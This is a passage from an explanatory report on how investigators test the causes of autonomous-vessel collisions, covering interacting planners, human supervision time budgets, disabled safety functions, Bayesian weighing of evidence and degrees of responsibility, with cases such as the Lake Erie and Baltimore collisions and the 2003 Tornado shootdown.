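The following month, one autonomous boat hit another that had stalled during a Navy test off California. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat approaches at high speed from starboard, hits a wave, rides over the other boat's foredeck and seems to carry on. The stalled boat looked like a Corsair, built by Saronic, and the other looked like a GARC, built by BlackSea Technologies. Reuters, which obtained the footage, reported on 20 August that officials had been trying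 to fix a software problem on the stalled boat when the other one hit it.

The public explanation of the two accidents together comes from one unnamed person, quoted in a Reuters report that TRT World carried. This person blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. Two other unnamed people told Reuters that the Pentagon had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. The pause doesn't establish that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

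A stall caused by a software fault is a component failure, so it isn't emergent. The collision might still have involved an interaction between the boats. For example, if the moving boat relied on the stalled boat to broadcast its position, and the stall also stopped the broadcast, the moving boat would have had no warning. No public evidence shows that this happened. It is also unclear whether a person or software was steering the moving boat, or whether its sensors detected the stalled one.

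### Two planners that cancel each other's turns

Two vessels can also collide even when each one's planner works well on its own. *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem* (Johnson, 2019) compares this to two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. This is a nuisance for pedestrians, but vehicles that can't stop or turn quickly may collide.

Identical planners can have this problem even if both turn the correct way. *NH-TTC* (2019) describes two simulated robots that have to swap places. Each makes the full manoeuvre needed to avoid the other, detects that the way is clear, and heads for its goal again, which recreates the conflict.

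Suppose two vessels, each 60 metres long and 12 metres wide, approach nearly head-on at 12 knots on routes 5 metres apart. Every 20 seconds, each vessel's planner calculates how far apart they will pass if both keep their present courses. If the distance is under 80 metres, the planner steers 10 degrees to starboard, as the rule for head-on meetings requires. Otherwise it steers back to its route and straightens up when it gets there. Each turn takes effect at once, to keep the arithmetic simple.

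| Seconds before they meet | Sideways gap | Predicted passing distance | What both planners do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 m | 5 m | Steer to starboard |
| 60 | 48 m | 177 m | Steer back to the route |
| 40 | 5 m | 5 m | Steer to starboard |
| 20 | 48 m | 91 m | Steer back to the route |
| 0 | 5 m | | Collision |

At 10 degrees, each vessel moves 21 metres sideways in 20 seconds, so the gap grows by 43 metres and then shrinks by the same amount. If either vessel had held its first turn, they would have passed safely.

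If one vessel instead holds its course whatever happens, the other vessel's planner still turns and returns once, but at 20 seconds it predicts a passing distance of only 48 metres, so it keeps turning and clears the other vessel by that distance. In this scenario, the harm occurs only when both vessels react. A supplier's tests may therefore miss the problem if the simulated ships don't react. In *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, for example, the other ships move in straight lines and never react.

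### Sharing the manoeuvre

One established remedy is to divide the work. *Velocity Obstacle for Polytopic Collision Avoidance for Distributed Multi-robot Systems* (2023) explains how this changes a common kind of planner, which rules out dangerous velocities much as Patil and colleagues' planner does. The forbidden velocities form a cone. In the ordinary method, the tip of the cone is at the other robot's velocity **v**₂. The reciprocal method moves it to

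(**v**₁ + **v**₂)/2

where **v**₁ is the robot's own velocity. Each robot then needs to make only half the change, and because its calculation allows for the other half, it has less reason to turn back. Both must pass on the same side for this to work.

The two papers differ on what happens if the other party doesn't react. *Velocity Obstacle for Polytopic Collision Avoidance* calls the reciprocal method unsuitable for obstacles that don't react, while *NH-TTC* reports that an agent that shares the effort still finds a safe course after a few steps. Both can be right, because the outcome depends on the time available. If a planner makes half of the remaining correction at each step, it has made 87.5 per cent of the full correction after three steps. A small robot can do that in a second or two, but a ship that takes 20 seconds to respond to its rudder needs about a minute.

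*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) adapts the idea to the collision rules. When two vessels meet head-on, each plans half the manoeuvre and assumes the other will make the other half. When they cross, the give-way vessel plans most of the manoeuvre and assumes the other will hold its course. In ten head-on and ten crossing encounters, no vessels collided or broke a rule. An earlier planner succeeded in 52 of 100 random head-on runs and 74 of 100 crossing runs. Some of its failures may have been deadlocks, in which neither vessel could proceed, so these figures don't give a collision rate.

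### What happens in heavier traffic

More vessels usually make the problem harder, but the published figures rarely isolate the effect of interaction. *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026) describes simulated vessels that all use the same trained policy. In light traffic, more than 96 per cent of runs succeeded and fewer than 2.5 per cent ended in a collision. In the hardest stage, success fell from 83.5 to 80.1 per cent. That stage also had narrower channels, wind and waves, so the difference can't be attributed to denser traffic alone. Minimum passing distances improved during that stage.

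*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports a stress test with three vessels, in which the vessel under test collided in 54 to 68 of every 100 scenarios. The researchers built the scenarios to make it fail, so these rates don't show how often it would collide in ordinary traffic. They also knew beforehand that the simplified planner had a weakness. It ranked threats and dealt with them one at a time, so avoiding one ship could put the vessel in front of another. An investigator should treat a limitation the designers knew about as a design choice and look for the reasons behind it.

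Mixed traffic may be riskier than traffic in which every vessel uses the same planner. Krasowski and colleagues tested their rule-following model in 4,049 critical scenarios. They found no collisions when every vessel used it, but the collision rate seems to have been about 3 to 4 per cent in mixed traffic, where some vessels followed fixed tracks and couldn't respond. Identical planners therefore don't always interfere with each other. Much depends on whether the planner is designed to assume that other vessels will react, and whether they do.

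### Replaying both vessels

A replay can't reproduce a reciprocal dance if the other vessel only repeats its recorded track. The investigator needs to run both planners so that they respond to each other. If different companies own the planners, each can protect its trade secrets by running its planner on its own computer and exchanging only positions, courses and speeds.

The investigator then repeats the replay with small changes in timing. In the head-on example, suppose the planners make their first check at a different moment:

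| First check, seconds before they meet | Passing distance |
|---|---|
| 90 | 26 m |
| 80 | 5 m (collision) |
| 70 | 69 m |
| 60 | 48 m |

If a clock is ten seconds out, a single replay would show a near miss, and the investigator might wrongly rule out the planners as the cause. Repeating the replay with different start times, message delays and module orders shows what share of runs end in a collision. If that share is tiny, the investigator should check the recorded timings closely before accepting that the planners caused the collision.

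To find out which interaction matters, the investigator removes one at a time, then tries combinations, as with suspected faults, keeping everything else live in each test. For the invented vessel, the investigator could smooth the track, give the planner fresh positions, block label changes or make the motor boat hold its course.

### STAMP and CAST

Replay can only test interactions that somebody has thought of. To find interactions to test, investigators can use the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Nancy Leveson developed. Her *STPA Handbook* describes accidents that arise from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed". *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains that STAMP treats safety as a problem of control rather than of component reliability.

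The investigator draws a diagram of everyone and everything that controls something else, including software, operators, managers and regulators. Arrows show the commands each can give and the feedback each receives. CAST, the method for analysing past accidents, uses this diagram to find out why the controls failed. For each controller, the investigator asks what it should have prevented, what model of the situation it was using at the time, and why its action made sense under that model.

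In Manson's account of the towing accident, the operator on the dock could unlock autonomy from a distance, perhaps without realising it. The captain, who was in the most danger, could not clearly see the mode or change it. The software could control the engine but may have had no information about the tow. This points to missing feedback and a missing control, roughly what the new display and button supplied. An investigator who settled on "operator error" as the cause might have recommended only more training.

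*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that an analysis is valid only within its frame, and that a detailed frame can make people too confident that a system is safe. If the investigator's diagram covers only one vessel, it can't show the reciprocal dance. CAST also doesn't measure how likely its explanations are, so the investigator still has to test them in a replay.

### Is it just an incomplete specification?

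One could object that emergent failures are ordinary design faults. If every part met its specification and the vessel still hit the boat, the specifications must have left out a requirement, such as that the planner cope with a jumping track, or that the planners of two vessels meeting head-on hold their turns until the vessels have passed.

This is mostly right, and it means that a finding of emergence shifts attention from the suppliers of the parts to the company that combined them, rather than clearing everybody. The next question is whether that company could have found the problem beforehand. Liu and colleagues had described jumping tracks in print, and *NH-TTC* cites 2008 work on the reciprocal problem, so a designer would have a poor excuse for never testing for either. A designer would have a better excuse for missing an interaction that appears in one simulated run in a million.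 If nobody was responsible for testing the combination, the investigation can report that as a finding too.

The objection is weaker when the vessels belong to different owners, because no single designer writes the specification for both. The collision rules have to serve as the shared specification, but *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) points out that they assign duties only between pairs of vessels. They don't explicitly cover encounters between three or more. Two owners could each follow a reasonable reading of the rules and still have planners that conflict when a third vessel arrives. Neither owner can fix that conflict alone, although Rule 2 still requires each vessel to depart from the ordinary rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

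Leveson argues that the best accident models go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved. *AUDITA* (2026) describes CAST as deliberately blame-free, since investigators use it to find out why and how an accident happened. Courts and insurers also need to know who was responsible and for how much. The same records can be used for both, but the investigator should finish the causal analysis first, because companies that expect to pay have a reason to argue about where one component ends and the next begins.

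## Testing what human supervision could have changed

Whatever kept the vessel on its course, an operator at the remote operations centre might have been able to override it. In the earlier replay, the vessel cleared the motor boat by 130 metres when an operator ordered a turn 60 seconds before impact. But the replay assumed that the operator had already noticed the boat, understood the danger and decided what to do. An investigator has to find out whether the real operator could have done this in time.

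### Four questions about the operator

The investigator should establish what the operator's screens and alarms showed and when, what a trained person could have understood from them, and whether an order would have taken effect in time. The operator failed as a supervisor only if the signs of danger appeared early enough, a competent person would have understood them, and an order would have worked. Otherwise the investigator should look at the design of the system or at how the company ran it.

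What an operator could have changed depends on what caused the invented collision. If the planner's objective was at fault, the display probably showed the boat in the right place, with a CPA of zero, for five minutes. An operator who was watching could have seen the danger without an alert. If the camera network labelled the boat a buoy, the display showed a buoy that the vessel would pass at a comfortable distance. The operator could have caught the mistake only by looking at the camera picture or noticing that the chart had no buoy there. If salt hid the boat from the cameras while waves hid it from the radar, the operator had no more information than the software did.

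As with the lookouts who judge the camera image, the fairest test uses people who don't know about the accident. The investigator can play the recorded screens to about ten qualified operators and give them as many other vessels to watch as the original operator had. If eight order a turn in time, the original operator probably made a mistake most colleagues would have avoided, but if only two do, the display or the workload is the more likely problem. These operators will expect something to happen, though, so they may react faster than someone six hours into a quiet shift.

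### A time budget for the invented collision

The investigator answers the last question by adding up the time each step takes, from the alert to the vessel's new course. The times below are illustrative, except for the 20-second turning time used in the replay. Real times should come from the logs and tests with operators.

| Step | Operator watching only this vessel | Operator busy with several vessels |
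|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 3 s | 15 s |
| Understand the situation | 15 s | 40 s |
| Choose a turn and enter it | 10 s | 15 s |
| Link delay before the order reaches the vessel | 2 s | 2 s |
| **Alert to order received** | **30 s** | **72 s** |
| Vessel takes up its new course | 20 s | 20 s |
| **Alert to new course** | **50 s** | **92 s** |

The vessel should receive the order at least 60 seconds before impact. It then takes up its new course 40 seconds before impact and passes at a distance of 130 metres. So the alert has to appear 90 seconds before impact for the first operator and 132 seconds before for the second.

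A turn could still physically work after the 60-second mark, but that mark is the last useful moment because the replay isn't accurate enough for anyone to rely on a much smaller margin.

| Alert appears before impact | Operator watching only this vessel | Operator busy with several vessels |
|---|---|---|
| 132 s | Clears by 267 m | Clears by 130 m |
| 90 s | Clears by 130 m | Collision |
| 60 s | Clears by 32 m | Collision |
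| 25 s | Collision | Collision |

In the earlier example of clocks that disagreed, the alert reached the centre 60 seconds before impact and the operator ignored it. That was a lapse, but the time budget makes it harder to blame the collision on the operator alone, because the alert should also have come sooner. Even a quick response would have cleared the boat by only 32 metres. If the vessel needed 25 seconds to turn instead of 20, the two craft would still have collided, because their centres would have been only 16 metres apart and they touch at anything under about 20 metres.

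Each second saved adds 3.25 metres to the passing distance, so cutting the link delay from two seconds to one achieves very little. Halving the 40 seconds the busy operator needs to understand the situation adds 65 metres. Zhang and colleagues describe one attempt to shorten this time, the Quickly Getting Into the Loop Display. It uses a standard layout and coloured alerts to show what has gone wrong, and lists a few possible responses.

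The busy operator could also slow the vessel before working out what was happening. Rule 8 requires a vessel to slow down or stop if it needs more time to assess the situation. Suppose the alert appears at 90 seconds, the operator notices it 15 seconds later and presses a "slow down" button three seconds after that, and the order takes two seconds to arrive. If the vessel then slows by 0.05 metres per second every second, which would stop it in about two minutes, the boat crosses ahead and passes about 105 metres from the vessel's centre. If the same operator had waited to choose a turn, the vessel would have hit the boat. Slowing down isn't always safe, because a vessel that was about to pass ahead of another craft could slow into its path.

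### How well people notice a failing system

Understanding the situation is the largest and least certain item in the budget. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that passive monitoring can leave operators "out of the loop", without a clear idea of what the system is doing when they suddenly have to take over. They may then take over too late, unnecessarily, or not at all. Once in control, they can still choose the wrong rudder angle or misunderstand who is doing what.

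An operator's chance of preventing a collision depends heavily on how many vessels they supervise. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal for one operator to supervise six vessels in quiet open water, spending about ten minutes of every hour on each. In the invented collision, the motor boat was on a collision course for at least the last five minutes. If the vessel raised no alert, the operator would have a (10 + 4)/60, or about 23 per cent, chance of looking at it at some point between 300 and 60 seconds before impact. The chance of preventing the collision would be lower, because some of those looks would end before the danger was clear or begin too late. Zhang and colleagues also warn that even one uncrewed vessel is hard to monitor with current displays.

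The display can change the operator's decision as well as its timing. In one simulator experiment in the review, an operator handled the same encounter with radar alone and then with a camera view added. With the camera, the operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply, but said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier judgement. The experiment was small, but it gives investigators a good reason to reproduce the operator's exact screens, including the camera's limited field of view and any delay in the picture.

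According to the review, explanations improve people's understanding more reliably than their trust, and extra information about the system doesn't consistently improve their awareness of the situation. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, interviews and prototypes, so the investigator needs to test the display that was in use, even though a supplier may argue that it explained what the system was doing.

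People may also be poor judges of how they would react to a faulty system. In another simulator study in the review, 82.5 per cent of cadets and 66.6 per cent of experienced navigators said they trusted the automation only slightly. Yet many of them kept trusting compromised systems, partly because instructors had set up the simulator and the trainees rarely questioned it. Operators may similarly fail to question a control room that their employer set up.

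For *Batten the Hatches* (2026), Von Brock, Raymaker and colleagues interviewed 20 people who worked on US Navy and Coast Guard ships, 16 of whom had been in charge of a ship's navigation. Eighteen said they would recognise a cyberattack by obvious failures. Eleven would look for technical signs, such as a warning from security software, and only six emphasised checking instruments against each other. A slow, false drift in the ship's reported position causes no obvious failure, so many of the interviewees might not suspect an attack.

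Sixteen of the 20 also described what they would do in three imagined emergencies: false GPS signals in clear weather, a loss of engine control in heavy traffic, and a failure of all electronic navigation in a crowded channel at night. All but one put safe navigation first, often by slowing down or heading for open water. Twelve would switch to a backup. They would then look for the cause, 15 by checking for physical damage and 10 by restarting the system. If they suspected false GPS signals, six would check the satellite signals or the expected accuracy of the position.

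This order of priorities is sensible, so an investigator should ask whether the operator made the vessel safe, not whether the operator identified spoofing within a minute. But a restart may destroy the evidence of what caused the emergency, even if restarting was sensible at the time.

The interviews record only what people expected to do, and the trust experiment is a reason to be cautious about such answers. Von Brock and colleagues recruited mostly through professional contacts, which may have favoured people with an interest in the subject. None of the emergencies involved a remote operations centre. Five of the 16 interviewees said they would navigate by eye when the electronic systems failed, which an operator ashore couldn't do if the cameras failed too.

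### The collision of VICAR 602 with a rowing scull

On 7 August 2024 in Baltimore, VICAR 602 cut a rowing scull in half. It had a collision-avoidance system, but somebody had switched it off for an endurance test. The vessel also had a reduced crew of two, and both were distracted.

With the system off, the crew's lookout was the main remaining safeguard. Their distraction was a lapse, since Rule 5 requires a proper lookout whatever equipment is on board. But the earlier decisions to run the test without collision avoidance and with fewer people made that distraction more dangerous. A time budget for this accident would start when an attentive person could first have seen the scull. Calculating it would require the vessel's speed and the time it needed to turn or stop.

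The U.S. Coast Guard wrote in its investigation report that an active system "may have prevented" the collision. That is plausible, but the report describes no test of it. A scull is hard to avoid because its hull is narrow and low in the water and its rower usually faces away from the direction of travel. A system that reliably avoids motor boats could fail to detect a scull, or detect it too late.

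Testing the claim wouldn't be very hard. The Coast Guard could have sent the vessel towards an empty scull, or a dummy of the same size, with the system on and a safety crew ready to stop the vessel. Ten runs on the same approach, at the same speed and in similar light, would have shown roughly how often the system detected the scull in time. If the sensors recorded data on the day of the accident, investigators could also have run it through the collision-avoidance software. In the Tempe case, Volvo at least simulated what its disabled braking system would have done.

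If the system had avoided the scull in nine runs out of ten, switching it off would be a probable cause of the collision. If it had avoided the scull in only one run out of ten, the Coast Guard's statement that it "may have prevented" the collision would still be true, but turning the system back on would do little to protect rowers. The decision to switch it off could be poor in either case, because a company should judge it by what the company knew beforehand, including whether the crew could do the system's job in addition to their own.

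### Decisions to disable a safety function

There can be good reasons to disable a safety function. A collision-avoidance system that stops or turns for every contact could interrupt an endurance test, and repeated false alarms could distract a crew in a crowded harbour. The investigator should find out who made the decision and why, what they replaced the system with, and whether everybody on watch knew. The logs should show when the function was disabled and whether anybody had meant to turn it back on. The investigator should also check whether the display clearly showed that it was off, because an operator who thinks the software is watching for traffic may pay less attention.

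Weakening two safeguards at once can increase the risk far more than people expect. Suppose a collision-avoidance system misses one dangerous encounter in ten and a full, attentive crew misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the danger in one encounter in 1,000. If the system is off and a smaller, distracted crew misses one in five, the danger is missed 200 times as often. These figures are invented, and real failures often aren't independent. A low hull, for example, is hard for both people and sensors to see. But a manager who separately approves turning the system off for a test and reducing the crew may not notice the combined effect.

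### The Lake Erie collision

Three days after the Baltimore accident, a 45-foot (about 14-metre) recreational boat hit an uncrewed research vessel on Lake Erie, about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. A laboratory of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was operating the uncrewed vessel, a 4.8-metre SeaTrac SP-48. The NTSB published its findings in October 2026 in report MIR-26-32.

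The remote pilot was working from home. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*, the uncrewed vessel's navigation cameras and video recording were off. The vessel was in "adapted hold" mode, in which it returned to preset waypoints whenever it drifted outside a 150-foot (46-metre) radius. The pilot was monitoring it only passively.

At about 19:12 on 10 August, the recreational boat approached at about 20 knots. The collision threw the boat's operator to the deck and caused a minor injury. The uncrewed vessel broke up and caught in the starboard propeller unit, and the two craft were still stuck together when they reached shore. The boat sustained about $100,000 in damage, and the uncrewed vessel, worth about $186,000, was a total loss.

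The boat's operator had six decades of experience but little chance of seeing the uncrewed vessel, because only about a foot (30 centimetres) of its hull was above the water, in three-foot waves. Schuler reports that the uncrewed vessel also had no way of sounding a warning. At 20 knots the boat covered about 10 metres a second, so if the operator had first seen the hull at 50 metres, he would have had about five seconds to react. In the wind-farm collision that CHIRP describes, a crew also didn't see a low uncrewed craft.

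The boat's radar, AIS and chart plotter were off, which the rules allowed for a boat of that size. The Maritime Executive reports that AIS would have shown the uncrewed vessel's position, but that radar would probably have picked up little return from the vessel's fibreglass hull. The NTSB still considered electronic detection unlikely in practice, given the recreational boats that usually operate in the area. AIS is a poor safeguard if nearby boats often don't receive the signal.

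The remote pilot had even less information. With the vessel's cameras off and the boat not transmitting AIS, probably nothing on his screen showed that the boat was coming. The vessel couldn't assess or avoid traffic by itself. The NTSB concluded that the vessel had no proper lookout and was a hazard to navigation, and that NOAA hadn't adequately assessed the risk of operating it in that traffic.

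Closer supervision might have prevented the collision. If the cameras had been on and the pilot had spotted the boat at 1,000 metres, he would have had about 97 seconds before the collision. If he had responded within the 30 seconds assumed above for a quick response, he would have had more than a minute left to move the vessel. Once under way at two knots, it could have moved ten metres in ten seconds, which might have been enough to clear the boat's path. This is a rough estimate, not an NTSB finding, and it assumes that he could judge the boat's course from a low camera among three-foot waves. He could easily have misjudged it and moved the vessel the wrong way.

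Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) and Schuler describe six recommendations, one to SeaTrac, three to NOAA and the rest to the U.S. Coast Guard:

1. SeaTrac should change the SP-48's design to make it easier to see and detect.
2. NOAA should revise its policies to ensure that other mariners can perceive its uncrewed vessels.
3. NOAA should require tests of whether the kinds of craft usually found in an area can detect each vessel.
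4. NOAA should require monitoring that suits a vessel's actual level of autonomy, its operating area and its mode.
5. The Coast Guard should develop and issue national standards for perceptibility, collision avoidance and navigational safety.
6. The Coast Guard should put those standards into its regulations.

The fourth recommendation is the most relevant to supervision. Holding position automatically doesn't provide a lookout, even though a vessel doing so may seem to need little attention. The recommendation leaves NOAA to decide how much monitoring is enough, and comparing the time a boat takes to approach with the time between checks could help. If a boat can approach from the limit of the camera's view in two minutes, a pilot who checks the picture every ten minutes will miss most approaches.

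The lack of national standards also left the authorities with basic questions after the accident. Two days later, the Coast Guard was asking for details of the vessel's operations, lighting and collision-avoidance system, according to an incident notice (NOAA, 2024).

Closer supervision is feasible, at least for a small fleet. The Coast Guard tested six ten-metre Saildrone vessels on the Great Lakes between April and November 2026. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) reports that each carried radar, AIS and a camera, and that people in control centres across three time zones piloted them around the clock. MarineLink gives no figures for near misses or vessels per pilot, so we can't yet tell from the trial how much the supervision reduced the risk.

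No decision by a learned component caused the Baltimore or Lake Erie collision. In Baltimore the collision-avoidance system was off, and on Lake Erie the vessel could not decide how to avoid traffic. Anyone who counts these collisions as failures of artificial intelligence will learn nothing from them about how often neural networks misread boats, and may overlook the simpler precautions that were missing.

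### Lapse, design or company decision

"Human error" can cover three different findings. An operator may have had clear information and enough time but failed to act. The system may have made it impossible for even a good operator to prevent the accident. Or the company may have chosen staffing, settings or procedures that made the failure likely. More than one can be true of the same accident.

Suppose the invented vessel's alert appeared 132 seconds before impact, but the operator ignored it because forty earlier alerts that shift had needed no action. Under the time budget above, even a busy operator could have acted. Checking each of the forty alerts for one minute would have taken only 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift, so lack of time is a weak explanation. The operator may instead have learned to expect false alarms. The investigator should then check how often colleagues ignored similar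 alerts. If most of them did, disciplining one operator won't prevent similar accidents.

Making the alert appear earlier doesn't solve this by itself, because it is likely to produce more false alarms. More encounters look dangerous two minutes ahead than one minute ahead, and many resolve themselves. The operator gains time but may become less attentive. A company can instead give each operator fewer vessels to watch, which shortens the response without adding false alarms but costs more. If the supplier had advised one operator for every two vessels and the company assigned six to each, the staffing is a finding against the company even if the operator was also careless.

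The Lake Erie findings point mainly to the organisation and the vessel's design, and the NTSB addressed its recommendations to NOAA, SeaTrac and the Coast Guard, not to the pilot. If the pilot turned the cameras off, that was a lapse if NOAA's procedure required a live picture in hold mode. If the procedure allowed the cameras to be off, the pilot was following a bad procedure. In Baltimore, by contrast, the crew's distraction was a lapse, and the way the test was set up made it more dangerous.

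Sometimes the people closest to the vessel recognise the danger but somebody overrules them. SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report* describes an uncrewed survey vessel whose marine team was worried about worsening weather. Commercial pressure extended the mission beyond the vessel's planned limits, and the vessel capsized in busy water on its way back to port. An investigator who looked only at the last few minutes might blame whoever was controlling the vessel, although someone else had made the earlier decision to extend the mission. Under the MASS Code, the master keeps overall responsibility, but a person can be responsible for a vessel without having had the information, time or authority to save it.

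## Apportioning the fault

Each test gives evidence for some causes of the collision and against others, but a single test seldom identifies the cause. The investigator has to combine the results before anyone can decide who should be held responsible for the accident.

### Combining the test results

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine evidence. For each possible cause, the investigator chooses a prior, which is its probability before the tests. The investigator then multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each test result, which is the chance of getting that result if that cause was the real one. Dividing each product by the total gives the new probabilities:

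probability of a cause = (prior × its likelihoods) / (sum of these products for all causes)

For the invented collision, suppose that the raw image is sharp, that the vessel turns in time in a replay with the true label inserted, and that the navigation residuals (the differences between satellite-based and radar positions) are normal. The priors and likelihoods below are illustrative.

| Cause | Prior | Sharp raw image | Timely turn with true label | Normal residuals | Product | New probability |
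|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded sensors | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0243 | 0.10 |
| Misperception | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1944 | 0.76 |
| Spoofing | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0072 | 0.03 |
| Flawed objective | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.0072 | 0.03 |
| Interaction | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.0216 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.2547, and misperception accounts for 76 per cent of that. The sharp image is strong evidence against degraded sensors but doesn't exclude them, because the radar may have failed. The replay cuts the probability of a flawed objective from 27 to 2 per cent, and the normal residuals then cut that of spoofing from 21 to 3 per cent. The ignored alert has no row because it can't be the only cause.

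### Weaknesses of the calculation

The results depend on the priors. In an area with frequent interference, an investigator might start with a probability of 50 per cent for spoofing and reduce the other priors in proportion. The probability is then 62 per cent for misperception and 21 per cent for spoofing.

The likelihoods are also questionable. If spoofing put the boat in the wrong place, correcting the boat's label might not make the vessel turn, so 0.9 looks too high. Lowering it to 0.2 raises the probability of misperception only to 78 per cent, so the choice makes little difference. Investigators should try several plausible values for each figure and publish the range of results.

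Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the test results are independent once the cause is known. If two lookouts examine the same frame and the investigator counts their opinions as separate results, the probability of misperception rises to 83 per cent and that of degraded sensors falls to about 1 per cent, even though the second opinion may have added almost no information.

The most serious weakness is that the calculation allows only one cause. In the earlier example of a vessel with both a buoy label and a 25-second TCPA limit, inserting the true label still produces a late turn. If the five causes would produce that late turn with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.7, the calculation gives the flawed objective 64 per cent and misperception 10 per cent. Both faults were present, but a higher probability for one cause lowers the probabilities of the others. The investigator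 should add a row for the pair and for any other plausible combination. The table also needs a row for causes that nobody has thought of, because the probabilities add up to 1 even when the real cause is missing.

### The Tornado shot down in 2003

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the misidentification was the immediate cause but that no single cause was to blame. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the military inquiry, lists eight contributory factors, some of which combine several failures.

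One was the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should reply automatically to a radio challenge. It had passed a ground check, and the navigator had checked its switches in flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it replied to any challenge during the mission. The inquiry ruled out outside damage and a crew member switching it off, and concluded that the equipment had a fault. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit display might not have shown.

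The Patriot computer's classification criteria were another factor. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Procedures also contributed. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all Coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about the aircraft around them. The rules of engagement didn't prevent the crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The inquiry also criticised the planning of air routes and the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

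The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The inquiry explained why each factor mattered but didn't give any of them a percentage. It also used "contributory factor" for findings with different strengths of evidence. It found that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the attack, but that the missing Mode 1 codes only made the attack more likely. If the suspected power failure also disabled Mode 1 on the aircraft, loading the codes would have made no difference.

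### Degree of responsibility

Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* separates uncertainty about whether something was a cause from how responsible it was if it was one. A 76 per cent probability that misperception caused the accident therefore doesn't mean that the network's supplier should pay 76 per cent of the costs.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use this measure for each cause:

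degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any of the six supporters could have reversed the result by voting the other way, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five supporters would have to change their votes before a sixth could reverse the result, so k is 5 and each supporter has a degree of 1/6. Anything that wasn't a cause has a degree of 0.

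The earlier case of the salted lens had two joint causes. Either a clean lens or a better-trained network would have prevented the wrong label and so, with a sound planner, the collision. The outcome depends on each fault without any other change, so each has a degree of 1. With the buoy label and the 25-second limit, correcting one fault changes the outcome only if the other is also corrected, so each has a degree of 1/2.

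These figures can't serve as shares of the damages, because they add up to 2 in one case and 1 in the other. They also create an odd incentive, because a supplier whose fault was enough to cause the collision has a lower degree of responsibility if another company's fault was also enough. In the Tornado case, the IFF fault has a degree of 1, because a working reply would have prevented the attack. The broad criteria would also have a degree of 1 if narrower ones would have excluded the Tornado's descent.

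The measure can also help designers find components that have no backup, because these have a degree of 1 for a safe outcome. If the camera, radar and AIS would each have been enough to keep the vessel clear of the boat, each has a degree of 1/3 for that outcome. The vessel can then lose any two of them and still stay clear.

The degree of responsibility, like actual causation, depends on how the investigator models the accident. In the earlier case, the operator took over from a planner that would also have hit the boat. The operator's degree is 1 if the model keeps the planner's late turn as it actually was, which means the turn never happened. But it may seem unreasonable to imagine the planner in control without that late turn. If the investigator rules out that combination, avoiding the collision also requires correcting the planner's limit, and the operator's degree falls to 1/2.

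### What people knew beforehand

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that the person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks every rifle is equally likely to hold the live bullet, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

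Suppose the owner of the invented vessel believed that the network never mistook boats for buoys. Based on that belief, the owner's degree of blame is 0. But suppose the logs show 12 such mistakes in 80 similar encounters, as in the earlier example. If every mistake would have led to a collision for which the owner had a degree of responsibility of 1, the degree of blame for an owner who had read the logs would be 12/80, or 0.15. A court may give more weight to what the owner should have known than to what the owner actually knew.

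People's judgements seem to follow the responsibility measure fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which people judged how responsible individuals were for a group's result in a counting game. A modified version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted those judgements better than a simple counterfactual test did. But people's intuitions about blame may be unfair. Chockler and Halpern also leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter for moral responsibility.

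### Four kinds of responsibility

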